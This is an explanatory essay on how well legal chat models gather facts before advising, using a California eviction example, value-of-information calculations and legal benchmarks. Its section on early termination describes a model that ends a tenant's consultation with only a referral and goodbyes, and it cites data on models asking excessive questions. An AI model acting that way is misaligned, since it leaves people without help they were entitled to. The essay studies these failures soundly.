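# Whether fine-tuned chat models gather enough facts before giving legal advice

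## What a legal consultation must find out, and four ways a chat model fails

In a legal consultation, a person describes a problem to an adviser, usually a lawyer or legal aid worker, who works out where the person stands in law and what they should do next. People also bring legal problems to chat models, which are language models trained to hold a conversation and follow requests. Some developers train these models further on legal material. Any adviser has to gather the facts the advice depends on, then stop gathering and give the advice, and a chat model can fail at either stage.

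A legal rule attaches a consequence to a set of conditions, which lawyers call its elements, and the consequence follows only if the facts satisfy all of them. An adviser who knows the rule but lacks the fact for one element cannot yet tell whether the rule applies. *Interviewing & Counseling in the Prospective Client Consultation* (Glesner Fines and Organ, 2026), a law school textbook published by CALI, teaches lawyers how to find the missing facts. Its chapter on detailed questioning, *Probing for Details and Confirming Information in The Middle of the Interview*, advises the lawyer to form a tentative theory of which claims or defences might apply and then look for the facts that bear on each element.

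### A tenant with an eviction notice

Suppose a landlord in California gives a tenant written notice to leave her flat within 60 days, without stating a reason. She asks a chat model: "My landlord wants me out in 60 days. I've never missed the rent and my daughter is in the middle of the school year. Do I have to go?"

The main rule is the state's Tenant Protection Act of 2019. The California Attorney General's *Landlord-Tenant Issues* explains that once most tenants have lived in their home for 12 months, a landlord can evict them only for a reason on a fixed list, such as unpaid rent or the owner's wish to move in. The California Department of Real Estate adds that the landlord's notice must then state the cause. The right advice therefore depends on how long the tenant has lived in the flat, which her message doesn't say. If she has lived there alone for three years, the notice is defective,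 and she should not give up her home because of it. If she moved in eight months ago, the Act does not yet require a reason, so the notice may well be valid, and she should start looking for another home or try to negotiate more time.

This assumes that the other conditions are met, for example because the flat is in an old block owned by a company, in a city with no eviction rules of its own. The Act exempts, among others, buildings less than 15 years old and many single-family houses owned by private individuals. The 12-month requirement also depends on co-tenants: according to the Department's summary, either all the tenants must have lived there for 12 months or at least one of them for 24. A tenant of 18 months whose partner became a co-tenant last spring might therefore have no protection yet, and an adviser who heard "18 months" and didn't ask about co-tenants would get the case wrong.

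How long she has lived in the flat is a key fact, meaning a fact that can change the correct legal advice in a given case. A consultation is underspecified while at least one key fact needed for a definite answer is missing. The adviser can still tell her some things straight away. The California Courts' *Give your tenant notice* makes clear that a notice is only a written warning that the landlord will start a court case, so nobody may lawfully put her out on day 61 without going to court, however long she has lived there.

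The tenant left out the date because she mentioned what was on her mind, and nothing in her situation indicated that the 12-month mark matters legally. Miranda Lam, a Vancouver lawyer whom the Canadian Bar Association interviewed, says it is ordinary for clients to leave out relevant facts that they don't recognise as worth telling, that embarrass them or hurt their position, or that they have forgotten. The studies of real clients discussed later give a better idea of how much they omit. Advisers can also miss what is missing, because, according to the textbook, people unconsciously assume facts that fill a gap, which often makes the gap harder to notice than to fill. An earlier chapter, CALI's *Preliminary Fact Gathering*, recommends that lawyers ask early about place and time, two details that can decide an outcome, and check how sure the client is of them.

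### The lawyer's duty to inquire

Lawyers have a professional duty to ask questions. Rule 1.1 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which US states adopt in their own versions, requires competent representation, including thoroughness and preparation. Comment 5 to the rule says that competent work includes "inquiry into and analysis of the factual and legal elements" of a client's problem. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Rules of Professional Conduct Rule 1.1* (2015) uses the same words. In *1.1 Competence*, the Association's annotation, Bennett, Gunnarsson and Kisicki (2023) interpret the rule as requiring lawyers to investigate all relevant facts. They list cases including one in which a lawyer handled a divorce without asking about the husband's military pension, and another in which a lawyer failed to ask a client a non-leading question about exactly where an accident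 had happened.

The duty has limits that matter for judging a chat model fairly. Comment 5 ties the required effort partly to what is at stake. Comment 3 allows a lawyer to help in an emergency outside the lawyer's usual competence, but only as far as the circumstances reasonably require. Neither comment requires a lawyer to gather every fact before giving any advice. In August 2023 the Association added a duty to "inquire into and assess the facts" to Rule 1.16, but that inquiry serves to decide whether the lawyer may take or keep the case, as shown by the text that the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's advisory committee published for comment. All these rules bind lawyers, not chat models, but they still give a reasonable standard for the help that a client needs, whoever provides it.

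Textbooks set out this duty as a sequence of steps. In the interview chart in Oxford University Press' *Issue*, the lawyer starts with the formalities, then listens, asks open and then closed questions, summarises, and invites the client to add anything else. The lawyer advises only after that, and the chart includes an explicit warning against advising "prematurely". The four failures below all depart from an order like this.

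### The four failures

A premature answer is definite advice that the model gives without knowing a key fact or saying that the advice depends on it. The model replies to the tenant's first message: "No, you don't have to go. In California a landlord needs a valid reason to evict you, and this notice doesn't give one." She writes back, "Great, so I can ignore it?", and the model agrees. The first reply happens to be right for the tenant of three years, though ignoring the notice is still a bad idea because a court case may follow. It is wrong for the tenant of eight months, who loses weeks in which she could have looked for a flat. The answer is premature in both cases because the model didn't know which tenant it was talking to.

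The model could have avoided this fault and still answered at once by giving conditional advice, which states how the answer depends on the missing fact: "If you've lived there alone for a year or more, the notice probably needs a reason, and this one has none. If you moved in more recently, it may be valid. When did you move in?" This works well when one or two facts are missing, but with six, a worried tenant has to work through a decision tree by herself.

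The opposite fault is over-questioning, where the model asks for facts that are already known, irrelevant or no longer needed for the advice. Suppose the tenant has explained that she has lived alone in the flat for three years, and has described the building and its owner. The model then asks, "Thank you. What is your monthly rent, and how long have you been living there?" She answers, "Three years, like I said. Do I have to leave or not?" Such questions take time and patience from someone who may have little of either. *LeCoDe* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 3,696 Chinese legal consultations for testing language models, gives a related example in which a client's friend is in detention for theft. The model asks what brand the stolen items were, which the client doesn't know, while the human lawyer asks how many the friend took, what value the police put on them and whether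 he has earlier convictions.

The line between thoroughness and over-questioning is not always clear, because whether a question is unnecessary depends on what the consultation is for. The CALI textbook encourages lawyers to ask about background beyond the legal elements, since the answers may reveal a problem nobody had suspected. For example, a question about the tenant's rent may seem irrelevant, but the answer could show that the landlord raised it unlawfully last year.

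A repeated greeting is an opening formula or self-introduction that the model produces again after its first turn. The tenant writes, "I moved in three years ago," and the model answers, "Hello! I'm your legal assistant, and I'm happy to help with your housing question today. Three years is useful to know." The reply doesn't misstate the law, but the greeting makes the tenant wonder whether the model has kept track of what she said before, and it takes up room in a conversation that may be short. It is also easy to spot, so it is a useful sign of a problem in the training examples.

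In early termination, the model ends the conversation before it has given usable advice or dealt with the client's question. After learning about the three years, the model writes, "Thank you for sharing that. I recommend speaking to a qualified lawyer. Take care, and good luck!" The tenant types, "But do I have to move out?" and gets another goodbye. She leaves knowing no more about her notice than when she came. The referral itself is sensible, and the California Attorney General urges tenants to seek legal help quickly. Lawyers have a comparable standard. A passage from the Model Rules quoted in OTLA Trial Lawyer (2023) lets a lawyer and client agree to a brief telephone call, but not one too short to produce advice the client can rely on.

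Reducing either of the first two failures can worsen the other. Training a model to ask more questions may stop it from answering too early but make it ask too many, so measuring only one of these failures can make a worse adviser look better.

### How researchers train and test these models

Supervised fine-tuning is further training of an existing model to reproduce example replies. The developer collects conversations, marks the replies that the model should learn, and gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers to make those replies more probable. The procedure does not separate the legal content of a reply from its manner or timing. If the examples greet the client in every turn, or always advise after the second question, the model can pick up those habits along with the law. Yuan and colleagues built three training sets from one set of consultations. The first used the lawyers'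 actual turns, the second paired each key fact with a question aimed at it, and the third used questions that each cover up to three facts.

A synthetic dialogue is a consultation transcript written wholly or partly by a language model. Real consultations are scarce and confidential, but a model can easily produce thousands of imitations. Yuan and colleagues criticise such data for failing to capture how clients really seek information and how lawyers pursue missing facts. They don't test this claim separately, and their own second and third training sets are partly synthetic by this definition, because language models generated the questions.

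To test a model, researchers need clients who can repeat the same case many times. A client simulator is a language model that plays the client, answering from a fixed list of facts. For the tenant, the list would contain the move-in date, and the simulator would reveal it only when asked. The simulator may answer badly, however. When Yuan and colleagues had a legal expert check 50 replies from theirs, the expert found 88% appropriate. A consultation in their tests can run to ten rounds. If each reply independently had a 12% chance of being inappropriate, about seven in ten full-length consultations would contain at least one inappropriate reply.

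A model judge is a language model that scores another model's replies against written criteria, such as whether the advice is complete. It replaces experts, who are slow and expensive, but its scores need to be checked against theirs. Yuan and colleagues report an agreement rate of 0.868 between model and expert ratings on 600 sampled pairs of dialogues. They report this figure for GPT-4o but elsewhere name the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the judge in their experiments. Their check also covered the quality of the final advice, and a model judge may not agree as closely with experts on other judgements, such as whether a question was unnecessary.

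### Why ordinary training may favour an immediate answer

Premature answers plausibly come from how developers train chat models. They typically train a model on example replies and then train it further to produce replies that human raters prefer. To a rater who sees a single exchange, a full answer looks more helpful than a clarifying question, because the question's benefit would only show a turn or two later. This training would reward answering the tenant at once, even if the model could recognise that facts were missing. *Transforming Legal Aid with AI*, by Goodson and Lu, describes a fictional tenant much like this one and states that developers have tuned chatbots to answer however little the user tells them. Goodson and Lu build legal software and offer no test of the claim, so it is best treated as a hypothesis.

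The pattern that the hypothesis is meant to explain has some support outside law. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models, all now old, 1,000 general-knowledge questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised the ambiguous ones, often 60–80% of the time. When simply given the questions, the models typically answered in more than 95% of cases, and even those that asked most often sought clarification on only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Supplying relevant passages made clarifying questions rarer still, which is a little worrying for legal systems that look up statutes before they reply.

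Su and Cardie blame the rewards used in training, but they did not vary the training, and their results have other possible explanations. Their question-answering task told the models to answer directly, which would discourage them from asking questions however they had been trained. Many of the models also labeled clear questions ambiguous, so part of their apparent ability to recognize ambiguity may be a tendency to answer "ambiguous" when the possibility is raised.

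Chat models also don't all lean the same way. *LHAW* (2026) tested models on long working tasks from which the researchers had removed information, and let them question a simulated user. Among the trials in which a model asked anything, a model judge flagged excessive questions in 38% of those with GPT-5.2, while Google's Gemini models were the most likely to ask too little, at 31%. If there is a general pressure towards immediate answers, developers can evidently offset it or even overcorrect. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) summarises one method of offsetting it, which scores each candidate question by the accuracy of the final answer it leads to and trains the model to prefer high-scoring questions. A direct test of the hypothesis would train copies of a single model on examples that differ only in when the adviser stops asking, then count the premature answers each copy gives to clients like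 the tenant.

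## When another question is worth asking

To count premature answers and unnecessary questions, a researcher needs a standard for when an adviser should stop asking. Statisticians developed one in the 1940s for a similar problem. A factory inspector who tests items from a batch must decide after each item whether to accept the batch, reject it or test another. *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (Wald, 1945) gives a rule for sampling until the evidence is strong enough to choose. The investigator sets the acceptable risk of each wrong decision. *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick, 1949) assigns losses to both wrong actions and further sampling. At each stage, the decision-maker either acts or gathers more information.

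A legal adviser must also choose, after each of the client's replies, whether to ask another question or give advice. Unlike items from a batch, the questions are not interchangeable. The tenant's move-in date may decide her case, but her landlord's first name has no bearing on it. The adviser therefore needs to estimate how useful each answer would be.

### The value of an answer

The value of information is how much an adviser can expect the advice to improve from learning a fact first. To calculate it, the adviser works out the expected loss of the best advice available now, which is the harm from being wrong multiplied by the probability of being wrong. The adviser then finds the best advice for each possible answer to the question and averages the expected losses, weighted by how likely each answer is. The value of the question is how far this average falls below the original expected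 loss. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to language models. At each turn, the model picks the question whose value most exceeds the burden of asking it, and if no question is worth that burden, it stops asking and commits to an answer.

Suppose the model would by default tell the tenant that her notice is defective, and that without her move-in date this advice has a 0.3 probability of being wrong. Wrong advice is a loss of 100 units to her, and a question is a loss of 5 in time and patience. There is an 80% chance that she can answer, which would settle the matter. The model should ask, because advising now has an expected loss of 0.3 × 100 = 30, while asking has an expected loss of 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 11. The 0.2 × 30 is the original risk, which remains in the 20% of cases where she doesn't know the date.

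Now suppose she has mentioned that her daughter was in first grade when they moved in and is now in fourth. The probability that the default advice is wrong might fall to 0.02. Advising now then costs 2, while asking costs 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.4, so the model should stop. With these costs the break-even probability is 0.0625, because 0.8 × 0.0625 × 100 = 5. The general rule for this simple case is to ask when

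(chance that she can answer) × (chance that the advice is wrong) × (cost of wrong advice) > (cost of the question).

Answering without asking for the exact date conflicts slightly with the definition of a premature answer, because the date could still change the advice. Even if the chance of that is only 2%, a flat "this notice is defective" would be premature. The model can fix this by adding "assuming you've been there more than a year", which takes the tenant almost no time to read.

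According to the textbook section *The Value of Information and Control*, the value of information is never negative, since the decision-maker can ignore it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for assistants that ask users questions. After any answer, the assistant can still do what it would have done without asking, so choosing again with the new information can't make the outcome worse on average. This holds only if the question changes nothing except what the assistant knows, and there is no benefit if the assistant doesn't adapt to the answer. If a model asks a tenant for the move-in date and then gives the advice it would have given anyway, the tenant has answered a question without getting better advice.

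A question also isn't worth asking just because the answer would reduce uncertainty. The tenant's street address would give the model a lot of new information, but it can't improve the advice if every street in the city falls under the same rules.

### When one mistake is worse than the other

The calculation above assigned a loss of 100 to wrong advice in either direction, but the tenant's two possible mistakes may differ a lot in severity. If she relies on a defence she doesn't have, she loses weeks she could have spent looking for a flat and may face a court case unprepared. If she looks for a flat she doesn't need, she wastes some weekends, and the mistake becomes serious only if she gives up her home. We can instead assign a loss of 100 to the first mistake and 25 to the second.

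*An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 2013; first published in 1991) gives a formula for how probable a hypothesis must be before acting on it. The threshold is C/(C + B), where C is the cost of acting if the hypothesis is false and B is the benefit of acting if it is true. Telling the tenant that she is protected therefore requires a probability above 100/(100 + 25) = 0.8. The model is only 70% sure, so its better default is to tell her to start looking for another home, which has an expected loss of 0.7 × 25 = 17.5 instead of 30. Asking now has an expected loss of 5 + 0.2 × 17.5 = 8.5. It is still worthwhile, but its net gain has fallen from 19 to 9 because the cautious default already removes some of the risk. Someone who thinks that giving up a protected home is just as bad would enter 100 for both mistakes and get the original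 result.

Higher stakes also raise the certainty an adviser needs before it stops asking. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, calculates this threshold for a robot that can carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse. The penalty is 5 for carrying out an ambiguous instruction and 1 for asking a needless question, so when ambiguity is the only concern, the robot should proceed only if it is more than 5/6 sure that the instruction is clear. When the concern is safety, the penalty is 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction and 2 for asking about one, so the robot must be more than 18/19 sure that the instruction is safe. Similarly, a question that would be excessive in a dispute over a parking fine may be necessary in an eviction.

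Stating the penalties for errors in the prompt may not be enough. Derner cites earlier work in which models given this information barely changed how often they declined to answer, or changed it in the right direction but by far too little.

### Facts that matter only together

An adviser following the rule described so far values each question as if it were the last one they could ask before giving advice. Heckerman and colleagues call this a myopic analysis, and it can lead the adviser to stop asking questions too early.

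Suppose the tenant has lived in her home for three years, but the model has no information about what kind of home it is or who owns it. Leaving other conditions aside, an exemption from the Act applies if the home is a single-family house and its owner is a private individual. Assume that each condition independently has a 0.4 probability of being true, and that wrongly telling the tenant she is protected or wrongly telling her she isn't would result in a loss of 100. The exemption then applies with probability 0.16, so telling her that she is protected has an expected loss of 16.

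If she says that it's a house, the probability of the exemption rises to 0.4, which is still below one half, so the best advice stays the same. It also stays the same if she says that it's a flat. The question therefore has no value by itself, and the same is true of the question about the owner. A model that evaluates them one at a time asks neither and is left with the loss of 16. If it asked about the house, and about the owner only if the answer was yes, the questions would add 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 7 to the loss on average, but no risk would remain as long as she knew both answers.

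An exact solution has to compare every possible sequence of questions, and the number of sequences grows exponentially. Heckerman and colleagues propose a shortcut for when no single question is worth asking on its own. They rank the questions by net value, then calculate the value of asking the top two together, the top three, and so on. If any of these sets is worth asking, the system asks the first question in the ranking and repeats the calculation. They mention a 1968 study in which looking only one question ahead did not significantly reduce the accuracy of a program for diagnosing congenital heart disease, so this limitation may often be harmless in practice. I expect it to matter more in law, where a rule typically requires several facts to hold at once.

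An adviser can also avoid the problem by asking about both facts in one message, like the questions in Yuan and colleagues' third training set that cover up to three facts. An adviser can also make the opposite mistake and ask too much. The move-in date and the start date of the first lease are each useful when neither is known, but once the tenant has given one, asking for the other usually adds very little.

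### Answering without waiting for the fact

The model can also give conditional advice instead of asking a question or giving definite advice. In the first example, suppose that reading both branches is a burden of 2 for the tenant, compared with 5 for a question. If she doesn't know her move-in date, she faces the same risk either way, so the risks differ only in the 80% of cases in which she knows it. In those cases, conditional advice adds the risk that she picks the wrong branch. It beats asking if 2 + 0.8 × (chance of picking wrongly) × 100 is less than 5, so she must pick wrongly less than 3.75% of the time.

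A tenant can probably work out whether conditional advice applies to her when the condition is "if you moved in more than a year ago". She is less likely to manage it when the condition contains a legal term, such as whether she has "continuously and lawfully occupied" the flat, so the model should then ask about the underlying facts and apply the term itself. But conditional advice has a benefit that the calculation leaves out. A tenant who can't remember when she moved in can check her lease later and find the advice that applies to her.

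People make a similar trade-off in conversation. In *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026), 125 participants chose replies in scenes such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are. When the bartender couldn't guess which kind of drink the customer wanted, participants were more likely to list everything if the menu was short and to ask a question if it was long. In a second experiment, participants rated a clarifying question as more likely when an instruction had two possible readings instead of one, but a third reading made no further difference. The ratings rose only slightly when a mistake would be more serious. People therefore seem to follow the theory roughly, at least in everyday situations like these.

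A model could also answer first and let the user correct it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues include this option and find that asking often brings no benefit when corrections are easy. Answering first suits a household assistant, because the user can see when it pours the wrong milk. The tenant can't see that her legal advice is wrong, and may find out only in court. But she can spot a false assumption if the model states it, which is another reason to include "assuming you've been there more than a year".

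Some advice doesn't depend on the missing fact. If the best choice is the same whatever the answer, the answer has no value for that choice, as *The Value of Information and Control* points out. The tenant should not ignore court papers, however long she has lived in the flat, so the model can warn her at once that the time to respond may be short. This warning is not premature, because the move-in date is a key fact only for whether she must leave. Giving the warning before the next question also protects her if she closes the chat without answering.

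Sometimes the deadline depends on a missing fact, such as the day she received the papers. The model can then tell her to work to the earliest possible deadline while it finds out, since responding a few days early usually does little harm and she can lose the case by responding late.

### What a question costs the client

The figure of 5 covers the tenant's time and patience, but she may also leave rather than answer. If she leaves with probability 0.1, and leaving without advice is as bad as getting wrong advice, the expected loss from asking rises from 11 to 5 + 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 6 = 20.4, still below 30. Asking stops being worthwhile when the chance of her leaving reaches about 20%. If a tenth of the remaining clients leave at each of five questions, 41% are gone before the advice arrives.

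Dong and colleagues treat every question as equally burdensome, and acknowledge that this simplifies people's experience. A seventh question may well be more burdensome than the first. Some questions are also distressing however short they are, such as asking a client whether her partner has hurt her, though the answer may reveal protections she didn't know about. Dong and colleagues want users to be able to decline questions, which would reduce this distress but not eliminate it.

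The risk of disclosure is harder to estimate. Lawyer-client privilege generally lets clients keep what they tell their lawyers out of court, but it may not cover a conversation with a chat model. Arshad (2026), in *What You Tell Your AI Could End Up In Court*, reports that in February 2026 a federal court in New York ordered Bradley Heppner, who faced securities fraud charges, to hand over defence notes he had drafted with the chatbot Claude. A Texas court, however, held that privilege did cover a consultation with ChatGPT in a commercial dispute, according to Gil (2026), in *התייעצתם עם AI לפני שפניתם לעו"ד. תצטרכו לחשוף את השיחה?*. Bradbury (2026), in *Your AI chats could be used in court*, cites a Washington Post finding that chat histories had already featured in 12 legal cases, but that count doesn't show how likely any one client is to be affected.

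Suppose the model asks the tenant whether she has ever sublet a room. If there is a 10% chance of a damaging answer, a 5% chance that the landlord obtains the transcript, and a loss of 500 if both happen, the question adds an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.05 × 500 = 2.5. The proof that information never hurts doesn't apply here, because the question creates evidence as well as informing the adviser. Conditional advice has an advantage in this case, since the model can explain how subletting would affect her position without her having to say whether she did it.

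### The numbers the theory needs

The figures in these examples are invented, and the theory doesn't provide a way to find the real ones. Dong and colleagues obtained probabilities by asking language models to state them. The two models they tested, both now old, had stated confidence that matched their accuracy reasonably well when they guessed animals, but less well when they diagnosed diseases from real conversations between doctors and patients. Legal consultations are probably more like the diagnoses. Controlled experiments can measure how often a model errs when a particular fact is missing, but not how often real clients leave that fact out.

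Setting the penalties for asking another question and for giving wrong advice involves choice as well as measurement. Derner describes the robot's penalties as preferences rather than estimates, and the tenant's preferences may differ from the developer's. A developer can easily see when users abandon a chat after too many questions, but may never hear that one of them lost her home. A developer who relies on what it can observe would therefore tend to set the penalty for questions too high and the penalty for wrong advice too low.

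Rough figures are often enough. In the first example, asking is worthwhile if the probability of error is above 6.25%, and halving the estimated loss from wrong advice raises that threshold only to 12.5%. Precision matters for facts near the threshold. Identifying those facts would take records of what real clients left out, how often the missing fact changed the advice, and what happened to clients who got wrong advice.

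## How the four failures are measured

Measuring how often a failure occurs requires a rule for recognising it and a count of the cases where it could occur. That count differs between failures because a model can answer prematurely only when a key fact is missing, and can repeat a greeting only if it has a second turn.

| Failure | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Premature answer | Consultations in which the model gives definite advice while a key fact is missing, without saying that the advice depends on it | Consultations that begin with a key fact missing |
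| Over-questioning | Requests for facts that are already known, irrelevant or no longer needed | All requests for facts |
| Repeated greeting | Model turns after the first that contain an opening formula or self-introduction | All model turns after the first |
| Early termination | Conversations that the model closes before giving usable advice or dealing with the client's question | Conversations that neither the client nor a turn limit cut short |

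*LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test built from 432 Chinese civil judgments, uses a simpler count of over-questioning. Each case has a complete version and an underspecified one. A model is over-asking if it requests more facts in the complete version, and its judgment is premature if it predicts the verdict in the underspecified version. This count doesn't require anyone to judge individual questions, but it misses a model that asks three useful questions and then five pointless ones. Experts checked that the complete versions contained the facts the court had recorded, so a sensible question about something else still counts as over-asking.

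### Hard cases

When a model asks several questions in one turn, evaluators should count the facts requested, so "When did you and your partner each move in?" counts as two. LexPilot and LeCoDe both tell the model to ask about one point at a time, which simplifies counting but doesn't show how the model would behave if it could ask eight questions at once. The simulated client that Yuan and colleagues use for LeCoDe may give no more than three facts per reply, so a model that asked for more would miss answers that a real client might give.

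Whether a request was necessary depends on what the model knew when it asked. Asking the tenant why her landlord wants her out is reasonable even if she doesn't know. Asking about the same fact twice is also reasonable if her first answer was vague or contradicted something else she said. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a test built from 461 Chinese and US court cases, gives credit for such verification questions.

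Courtesies such as "Thanks, that helps" and "I'm sorry you're dealing with this" can come anywhere in a conversation, while a greeting such as "Hello, I'm your legal assistant" makes sense only at the start. If the tenant comes back after two days and writes "Hi again", a "Hi" in return is not a failure. Yuan and colleagues told their annotators to delete "hello", "thanks" and "goodbye" from the lawyers' transcripts, so LeCoDe can't show how often human lawyers say them. None of LeCoDe, LexPilot and DLawBench measures repeated greetings, although a simple text search would catch most of them.

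If the turn limit ends a conversation while the model is still asking questions, the conversation belongs in a separate "unfinished" category. Many tests avoid this category by making the model give advice at the limit. LeCoDe does so after ten rounds. LexPilot does so after three, and requires a verdict of "supported", "partially supported" or "dismissed" on each of the client's claims. These options don't allow conditional advice, so an unqualified verdict at the limit doesn't show when the model would have stopped asking questions on its own.

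Early termination is also impossible to observe unless the test allows it. In LeCoDe, the model can only ask or advise. In one task of *Ready Jurist One* (2025), a set of simulated legal settings, the client works through a list of topics and may end the dialogue only after confirming that they have discussed them all. A model that tends to end conversations too soon would have little chance to do so in either test. When a test does allow early endings, "usable" should mean specific enough to act on, and the correctness of the advice should be scored separately.

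Conditional advice is the hardest to classify. In a pilot study, the LexPilot team sorted replies to underspecified consultations into four types: saying the information is inadequate, giving general advice that discusses the possible scenarios, giving general advice that ignores the missing facts, and predicting the verdict outright. Only the last fits the definition of a premature answer. General advice that ignores the missing facts, such as "keep your receipts and try to negotiate", isn't definite enough to be premature, but if the model stops there, it has terminated early.

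A reply counts as conditional advice only if it names the missing fact, so "This may depend on your circumstances" doesn't count. Pairing each incomplete case with a complete one helps to expose blanket hedging, because a model that hedges by default will also do so when nothing is missing. *InsufficiencyBench* (2026) uses 58 base questions on US law and 144 variants that each lack a material fact, and reports that models tended either to hedge indiscriminately or to assume the missing fact without saying so. LexPilot's main test has no label for conditional advice. Its judge must classify every reply as either predicting or asking, and if a reply does both, the judge goes by whichever dominates.

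### Why the rates belong together

A model that asks the tenant one question and then refers her to a lawyer would score perfectly on both over-questioning and premature answering, even though it would be useless to her. It has almost no opportunity to ask too many questions, and it can't answer prematurely because it never gives definite advice. Similarly, a model that always gives advice in its first turn has no later turns, so its rate of repeated greetings is undefined. Showing that rate as zero in a table would make the model look better than the data justify.

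A combined score can hide which of two opposite errors a model makes more often. LexPilot uses macro-F1 to score how well a model tells complete consultations from underspecified ones. For each of the two classes, precision (P) is the share of the model's labels for that class that are right, and recall (R) is the share of the class that the model finds. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), and macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. Suppose two models are each tested on 100 consultations of each kind. Model A answers prematurely in 20 of the underspecified ones and over-asks in 40 of the complete ones, while model B answers prematurely in 40 and over-asks in 20. Both have a macro-F1 of 0.70, but B gives twice as many people advice that they shouldn't yet rely on. LexPilot therefore also reports the two error rates separately. *InsufficiencyBench* scores how well models identify what is missing using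 a variant called F2, which is 5PR/(4P + R). F2 gives more weight to recall, so overlooking a missing fact lowers the score more than naming one that doesn't matter.

The average number of turns is ambiguous for a similar reason. In LeCoDe's tests of models that are now old, GPT-4 obtained 36% of the listed facts in an average of 4.9 rounds, while ChatLaw, a legal-specialist model, obtained 17% in 4.4. Judged by turns alone, they would look about equally efficient. ChatLaw often gave advice without asking questions first.

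### How much the model finds out

Fact recall and its relatives measure what the model learned. Yuan and colleagues have a language model read each finished conversation and match what came up against the annotators' list of facts. They then calculate five scores for each case and average them over all cases:

- Fact recall is the number of listed facts obtained, divided by the number on the list.
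- Importance-weighted recall is the total weight of the facts obtained, divided by the total weight of the list. Annotators gave 3 points to facts that directly affect the legal outcome, 2 to supporting facts and 1 to opinions or procedural details.
- Recall after five rounds counts only the facts obtained by then, still divided by the whole list.
- Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) rewards a model for getting the important facts early. The weight of the fact in position i is divided by log₂(i + 1), so a fact counts in full if it comes first, 63% if it comes second and 50% if it comes third. The sum of these values is then divided by the sum for the best possible order.
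- The number of turns is the number of question-and-answer pairs, leaving out the client's first message and the final advice.

The annotators describe the 1-point facts as having no direct bearing on the case, so these are not really key facts. Plain recall still counts them, so a model can raise its recall by over-questioning. Weighting the facts reduces this effect but does not remove it, and the weights are partly a matter of opinion. In a pilot round, annotators agreed on 80% of the weights.

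Recall also counts facts that the client mentions unasked, so DLawBench has two scores for gathering information. Fact Coverage is the share of annotated facts that the model collects by any route, and Inquiry is the share of expert-specified questions that it asks. GLM-5.1 scored 77% on Fact Coverage and only 36% on Inquiry. Elicitation is the average of the two scores. DLawBench then scores the memo the model writes at the end. Fact Resolution measures whether the memo treats each fact in line with the court record, and Issue Resolution measures whether it covers the legal points that experts listed. Resolution is the average of these two. Fidelity measures whether the consultation supports the memo's claims.

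LexPilot judges questions more leniently. When a model must ask something, it succeeds if at least one of its questions in two rounds concerns the point in dispute and can be answered from the case facts. LexPilot scores the final predictions with quadratic weighted kappa, which measures how closely the model's verdicts agree with the court's. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Confusing "supported" with "dismissed" carries four times the penalty of confusing either with "partially supported".

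### One consultation scored

Suppose the tenant with the 60-day notice has said in her first message that it gives no reason. Five facts remain on the simulated client's list. She moved in 18 months ago (weight 3), her partner joined the lease eight months ago (3), the notice arrived on the 3rd (2), she has phoned the landlord twice without getting an answer (1), and she suspects that he wants a higher rent (1). The model asks six questions:

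| Round | Subject of the question | Listed fact obtained | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether she has contacted the landlord | Two unanswered calls | 1 |
| 2 | The landlord's first name | None | – |
| 3 | Why he wants her out | Her suspicion about the rent | 1 |
| 4 | Whether she has contacted the landlord | None that is new | – |
| 5 | How the notice reached her | None | – |
| 6 | When the notice arrived | The 3rd | 2 |

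In round 3 the model also introduces itself again. After round 6 it tells her she doesn't have to leave, because her landlord needs a reason and this notice gives none.

The model obtained three of the five facts, so its fact recall is 60%. Those facts' weights add up to 4 out of 10, so its weighted recall is 40%. After five rounds it had only two facts, or 40%. It used six turns before giving advice, and its questions in rounds 2 and 4 were unnecessary, so its over-questioning rate is 2 out of 6. The question in round 5 also produced no fact, but it was reasonable because the way a landlord delivers a notice can affect whether it is valid. The simulated client said "I don't know" only because the list had no entry for it. Counting the advice, the model had six turns after its first, and one contained a repeated greeting. The advice was premature. It was probably also wrong, because the client's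 partner joined the lease eight months ago and she may not yet have the Act's protection. The model answered her question, so this wasn't early termination.

The facts came out in the order 1, 1, 2, which gives a discounted sum of 1 + 0.63 + 1 = 2.63. The best order for these three facts would give 3.13, so the NDCG is 84%, even though the model missed both of the facts that decide the case. If the best order includes all five facts, its sum is 6.71 and the score falls to 39%. LeCoDe's formula doesn't make clear which version it uses. Its results suggest the version that counts only the facts obtained, since GPT-4 scored 75% on NDCG while obtaining only about a third of the facts.

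A second model asks one two-part question, about how long she and anyone else on the lease have lived there. It obtains both 3-point facts in that one turn and tells her that the notice may well be valid. Its plain recall is 40%, lower than the first model's 60%, but its weighted recall is 60% and it gives her better advice.

### Does the simulated client follow its instructions?

All these scores are reliable only if the simulated client answers properly. The model's recall drops if the client withholds a fact after a good question, and the model gets undeserved credit if the client volunteers facts after a bad one.

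The LexPilot team tested this with 72 cases and four questions per case. Two legal experts wrote the questions and judged the replies. When a question asked directly for a missing fact, the simulator gave a correct and sufficient answer in 94.4% of cases. When the question asked for the same fact indirectly or in everyday language, it did so in 91.7%, a difference small enough to be chance. When the question was vague and only mentioned the legal topic, the simulator revealed hidden facts in 5.6% of cases. The fourth question repeated the direct one after the researchers had deleted the answer from the simulator's information, and the simulator properly replied that it didn't know in 93.1% of cases.

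These are good results, and the test with the deleted answer is especially useful because an invented answer would be hard to spot in an ordinary conversation. But experts wrote the questions, and models' own questions may be less clear. The team says the check doesn't estimate error rates in full conversations.

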